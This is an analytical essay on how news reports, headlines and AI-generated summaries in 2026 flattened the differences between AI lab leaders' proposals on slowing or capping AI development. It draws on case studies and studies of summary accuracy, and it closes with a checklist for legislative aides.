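Altman and Brockman, who both signed for OpenAI, may not care equally about the ceiling. In his November interview with the New York Times, Altman said that they differed over the risks and safeguards. EconoTimes, which reported the interview, added that they discuss these differences and work towards a shared position.

Altman's statements show that he personally supports a limit. In early November he posted that people should not cede control to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. On the podcast he called himself an accelerationist by nature and said he had come to support a cap with regret. Neither remark shows what Brockman thinks. He may want a looser or stricter limit than Altman, or the same limit for other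 reasons.

Altman and Brockman may have left out the first threshold and the means of enforcement because they could not agree on them. It is just as possible that nobody at OpenAI had worked them out, since Pachocki had proposed the measure only the week before. Either way, a legislator who wants "OpenAI's view" of a particular threshold should not assume that the essay gives one, or that the two men would agree.

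Altman also told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss or even advocate handing it over deliberately. A ceiling on capability helps mainly with accidents. A limit based on perplexity would not stop a company's directors from choosing to let a fairly ordinary model run the business. Addressing Altman's concern about deliberate handover would require something closer to Burnham's rule.

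### "Stop us, please!" and narrower reports

In their column, VandeHei and Allen described each lab's proposal in a separate, mostly accurate item, and noted that Hassabis was endorsing someone else's call. But according to the summary attached to the column, all three labs "pleaded for strict limits", which fits Amodei best and Hassabis hardly at all. VandeHei and Allen also wrote that "all the top labs" had spoken out within hours, but they mentioned no statement from Meta or xAI.

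The words "stop us" fit Altman and Brockman somewhat better than Amodei, who had explicitly rejected stopping. Altman and Brockman wanted labs to keep building up to a threshold, then stop there until they could prove that their safeguards worked. Labs could have to stop soon. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times.

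The best support for the headline comes from the column's report on lab employees. VandeHei and Allen reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Those employees want someone to stop the labs, but the headline attributes their view to their bosses.

Axios had covered Amodei's essay more narrowly two days earlier. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was accurate and did not mention begging, but it led with the six-week delay, which probably matters less than the waiting period. Reuters put the "speed limit" in its headline, and Constantin's headline said that OpenAI wanted limits on "how much smarter than people AI can get". A reader who saw both headlines would know that one proposal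 was about speed and the other about capability.

Faisal wrote on Paktechstan, a small Pakistani technology site, that Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation, while Altman and Brockman had named no first threshold, timetable or means of enforcement and had not mentioned a role for government. He also explained perplexity and its faults. A legislator's assistant who read only one short article about OpenAI's proposal would have learned more from Faisal's than from the Axios column.

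## How reports and summaries lose the differences

A short article on a small Pakistani website distinguished between the proposals of 30 November, but the headline and summary of a longer Axios column did not. Lack of space alone therefore does not explain why differences between the leaders disappear.

In the eight cases, reporters also erred in both directions. They tended to exaggerate agreement when the leaders asked for rules or a slower pace, and disagreement when the subject was timelines or open weights. The most likely reason is what reporters considered news. Few people expect companies to ask for restraint, so the story was that several were asking at once, and what each one asked for seemed like a minor detail. The debate over open source already had two familiar camps, and a reporter in a hurry could put each new statement into one of them. Reporters described the Pentagon dispute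 both ways, as two companies with the same red lines and as a feud.

### Seven changes that recur

1. A condition or probability disappears. Hassabis gave a range of five to ten years at Davos, and an aggregator told its readers that some executives "expect a decade or more".
2. Different definitions become one. At the G7 lunch Amodei and Altman both seemed to be forecasting the same thing for a year or two ahead, but Amodei meant AI that beats people at everything and Altman meant "systems with astonishing power".
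3. Support for a direction turns into agreement. On 12 September Altman accepted one of Amodei's three steps, letting outside evaluators into the lab. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, wrote that Altman had chimed in "to back the proposal too".
4. The diagnosis stays and the remedy goes. Hassabis's July plan allowed for a coordinated slowdown among the labs. Axios kept the slowdown in its first sentence. A rewrite of the Axios report, ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026), changed it to "industry-wide action", which could mean anything from a shared software patch to a halt.
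5. The headline is stronger than the article. In 2023 an editor wrote that Altman "pleads with Congress", but he had told the senators what they "might consider".
6. An argument becomes a feud. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, had a headline about an "outrageous lie" and the death of Amodei's father. The two men were arguing about whether Amodei thinks only Anthropic should build AI, as Huang had said and Amodei denied.
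7. A company speaks as one person. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July petition on pacing AI research, but Altman did not, as The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* pointed out. Neither "OpenAI backs the petition" nor "OpenAI stays out" would be accurate.

Most of these changes are deletions, and deletion tends to make the leaders look alike. They share general worries but differ over who decides, by when and on what condition. Those details are usually in the later paragraphs and subordinate clauses that an editor cuts first. For example, the June and July plans from Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI could all be summarized in one word as "regulation", or in one sentence as calls for outsiders to test the most capable models before release. A reader would need another sentence or two to learn that OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a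 model whatever the testers found.

Headlines can also misstate a lab head's reasons. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026), a Reuters story about Amodei's September essay, gave "fears over misuse" as the reason in its headline and opening. Misuse means people doing harm with AI. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face, and neither was about misuse. The story gives both reasons further down. The difference matters to a legislator because screening customers helps against misuse but not against a model that goes wrong inside the lab.

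Readers of the same article may see different headlines. The on-page headline of CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026) used Amodei's own term, "pacing the frontier", but the page title shown in the browser tab was "AI race needs to slow down: Anthropic CEO".

### From a petition and a podcast to a bullet point

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, and the podcast "Invest Like the Best" released an interview in which Altman talked about slowing down. The news agency AFP reported the two together, and by mid-September an AI-written summary had put both into one sentence.

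| | The petition | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| **Original words, 28 July** | The US government should support an effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", but without regulatory capture or collusion |
| **AFP in The Standard, late July** | Asks the government to "help slow down the release" of models, followed by the exact request | Developers "might need to" slow down voluntarily; quotes both conditions |
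| **AFP in Inquirer, nearly the same text** | Headline: "AI leaders call for industry slowdown" | Same headline |
| **AFP in The Straits Times, 12 September** | Asks the government to help "deliberately pace" the frontier; no mention of tools | "Might need to" remains; both conditions gone |
| **AI-written bullet on the same page** | "Calls for regulation grow" | "Supporting a voluntary slowdown" |

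The opening of AFP's July report was wrong about the petition in two ways. The signatories wanted the means to slow down rather than an actual slowdown, and they were writing about automated research inside the labs rather than product releases. But the report's next sentence quoted their request exactly. Fortune (2026) got the request right in one sentence, writing that the staff wanted tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

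AFP's July account of Altman's remark was very good. It included his reason for a slowdown, which was to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". It also included his two conditions, that a slowdown should not feel like regulatory capture "for anyone" or like "collusion among the frontier labs". The conditions are the most useful part for a lawmaker because they concern antitrust law, and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver six weeks later.

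The Standard's headline kept the word "may". Inquirer's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare* presented the same material as a call by "AI leaders" for a slowdown, though Altman had only said that one might become necessary and most of the signatories were employees.

By September, these events had become background in another story, The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). AFP gave Altman one sentence, which left out the conditions. It also said that Anthropic had called in June "to slow or suspend development", although the June paper had asked only for the option to do so. Reports probably lose many conditions in background paragraphs, because the reporter is compressing an old story that nobody will check again.

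Three bullet points labelled "AI generated" appear above the article. One presents Altman's "might need to" as support. It also presents the petition as part of a growing call for regulation, although the word "regulation" does not appear in AFP's article. Another describes Amodei as "seeking a cautious middle ground". In the passage AFP quoted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had sought a middle way in the past, "but" he was now convinced that the risks required "even more prudence". The summary presents the position he was moving away from as his current one.

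The timing makes the error about Altman hard to catch. The Straits Times published AFP's story at 12:07 p.m. New York time. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Altman posted "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" at 12:30. Someone who checked the bullet that evening would have found it roughly true because of that post, which was not in the article.

An AI-written summary can keep some of the differences. Frontier Voices' *Regulation* begins by saying that the leaders all want some oversight but that "the specifics reveal deep fault lines", and it describes what several of them want. However, it says Altman softened "considerably" between his 2023 proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency and February 2026, though he repeated that proposal at the Delhi summit the same month. The page has no date and covers nothing after February, so it leaves out Amodei's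 return to mandatory testing in June. Readers would rightly expect the leaders to disagree, but would get an outdated account of their positions.

### What studies have measured

One chain cannot show how often this happens. The largest study of AI-written answers about the news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the design. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers. The main results are in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*:

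- 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.
- 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information.
- Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The 45% can include correct answers that cited the wrong source, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini also raised the average. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35% of theirs.

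The EBU and BBC reported improvement since an earlier BBC study, but warned that the results are not directly comparable. They tested the assistants of spring 2025, and error rates are probably lower now because models have improved a lot since then. But more people may be relying on the assistants. EBU (2025) cited a survey in which 7% of online news readers, and 15% of those under 25, used an AI assistant to get news.

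A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists mistakes that reviewers should look for. One is an over-confident tone, as in the bullet about Altman. Another is incorrect attribution of syndicated content, meaning articles that one organisation writes and others republish. For example, someone who found the July AFP story in both The Standard and Inquirer could think that two newsrooms had confirmed it.

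For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had ten models summarise scientific papers and checked 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. A summary could overgeneralise by dropping a limit on who the finding applied to, changing "was effective in this trial" to "is effective", or turning a result into advice. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 26% to 73%.

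Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries by people. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the AI summaries, which means 55% of them would overgeneralise, not quite three times as many. Changing "may have to pace" to "supporting" a slowdown is much the same error, but the study covered scientific papers, so its rates may not apply to essays by company leaders.

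Experiments suggest that an accurate article doesn't fully correct the impression left by a misleading headline. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people articles with headlines that stressed either the main point or a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly over a year but fallen by 10% over a decade. Misleading headlines on factual articles mainly affected what people remembered, while those on opinion pieces affected the conclusions people drew. The experiments were small, but the result for opinion pieces is relevant because much of what the lab leaders publish is argument.

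Much of the audience for a news article probably sees only the headline. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, examined more than 35 million Facebook posts containing links and found that people made about 75% of shares without first clicking the link. Some of them may have read the article elsewhere.

Reporters' reliance on companies is another possible cause. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study covers only one country, predates ChatGPT, and does not show that such reporting hides differences between companies, which have good reason to tell reporters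 how they differ from competitors. This explanation fits the G7 summit better, because OpenAI supplied some of the talk of consensus there.

None of these studies measured whether coverage preserves disagreements between named people, let alone between the heads of AI labs. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. One group of readers would get the leaders' own statements and another would get the news reports. Both groups would then read a description of a bill and say which leaders would support it. If the group given news reports did much worse, the coverage would have lost information that matters for policy.

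### The case for the press

AFP's September article, published about two hours after Amodei's 3,800-word essay, is about 400 words long. It left out all three of his steps but quoted his central demand together with the qualification that "progress will still seem fast". AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters story went up some nine hours later and was much fuller. It included the three steps, the point that Amodei was not asking anyone to halt training, the antitrust exemption and the limit set by China's progress.

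The longer reports still contained mistakes. The Reuters story said that Anthropic would install outside reviewers "inside frontier AI companies", though it could only promise that for itself. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined previous industry-wide calls for any kind of slowdown". Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though the claim may be true of the July petition. Mistakes like these come from writing quickly about people with long records. They are easy to correct the next day, and they do not suggest that anyone was trying to manufacture agreement.

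Many journalists reported the disagreements, including writers for the Associated Press and Semafor in September. In July, Constantin (2026) included the clause about slowing the industry "if needed" in a one-line description of the article *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Readers could usually find the information by reading a second report.

Reporters can also supply what a leader left out. Hassabis did not say in his July essay when he wanted his standards body to start work, but he told Axios that it should take "months" and that the body would ideally be running before the end of the year. He also said that he wanted a majority of independent members on its board, whereas in the essay he said only that the board would include independent experts.

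The leaders themselves make it easy to report that they agree. Musk wrote "Dario is right", so a reporter who writes that he agrees with Amodei has added hardly anything. Altman began with "I agree with Dario" and made his one promise later in the post. Hassabis told Axios that the other lab leaders agreed with his plan "at a high level". Such public praise commits a company to almost nothing and makes it look responsible, so its leader has little reason to be more precise. Wheatley's article overstated Altman's support but printed Altman's full post underneath, so a careful reader could see what Altman had not said.

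When a proposal comes late in a long essay, a reporter on a tight deadline may well quote the opening instead. Amodei opened his November essay with his early career as a biologist and what AI could do for medicine before turning to legislation. Mowshowitz, who takes the proposals seriously, called Amodei's habit of opening with AI's great potential "the most frustrating thing" about his essays.

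Paywalls explain only some of the loss. Altman set out his international forum in the Financial Times and discussed his differences with Brockman in the New York Times, so many people know of both only through other outlets. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) repeated the opening of a New York Times report, in which Amodei "called for a global slowdown". He had in fact asked for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible", and his plan for the democracies did not depend on it. But Amodei's essay, the petition and all the replies on X were free to read when the errors of September were made.

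With long podcast interviews, though, the press probably preserves more than it loses, at least on the first day, because hardly anyone will listen to an hour or more of conversation to find two sentences. Most people who know of Altman's conditions about collusion and capture know of them because someone at AFP listened and wrote them down.

The leaders are to blame for vague endorsements, and editors for headlines that go beyond the article. Publishers of unchecked AI summaries are the easiest to fault, because the text they need to check the summary against is on the same page. Reporters are the least to blame, particularly those who covered a statement when it was new.

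### Checks for a reader or a legislative aide

A legislative aide who has a quarter of an hour can catch most of these errors:

- Write down who is speaking, by name and job. "OpenAI", "the labs" and "AI leaders" are not people.
- Find the first report of the remark. Later ones may have cut it to a clause.
- Open the original and search for "if", "but", "may" and "not". Long essays often have a contents list that leads straight to the proposals.
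- Complete this sentence: "This person wants someone to make these companies do this by this date." Any blank is something the leader left open or the reporter left out.
- Ask whether two leaders who "agree" would want the same bill.
- Check whether two articles are the same agency story.

The headline of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (9 September 2026) attributes the plea to labs. The article opens by reporting that AI executives and researchers are urging governments, competitors and outside institutions to impose restraint. The first two people it quotes are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jacob Coxon, who was leaving Anthropic in protest. Neither runs a lab, and Coxon was unlikely to be speaking for Anthropic.

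Pachocki said that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once someone grasps what is at stake. This criticizes racing but doesn't ask anyone to act. He also said that day that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns", meaning that labs would slow themselves down. An aide trying to complete the sentence could fill in Pachocki's name, but no government body, rule or date.

Before dismissing the headline, the aide should then look for better support, such as the call for mandatory safety requirements that OpenAI's head of global affairs made at about the same time, or the July petition's request for the government's help. So people at the labs wanted outside help, but they asked for different things, and nobody at the top of a lab had yet asked to be stopped.

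A senator considering a bill to force a pause could cite Pachocki for the view that the present pace is dangerous, but not as a supporter of the bill. An accurate but duller headline would have been "OpenAI's chief scientist hopes labs will slow down voluntarily".
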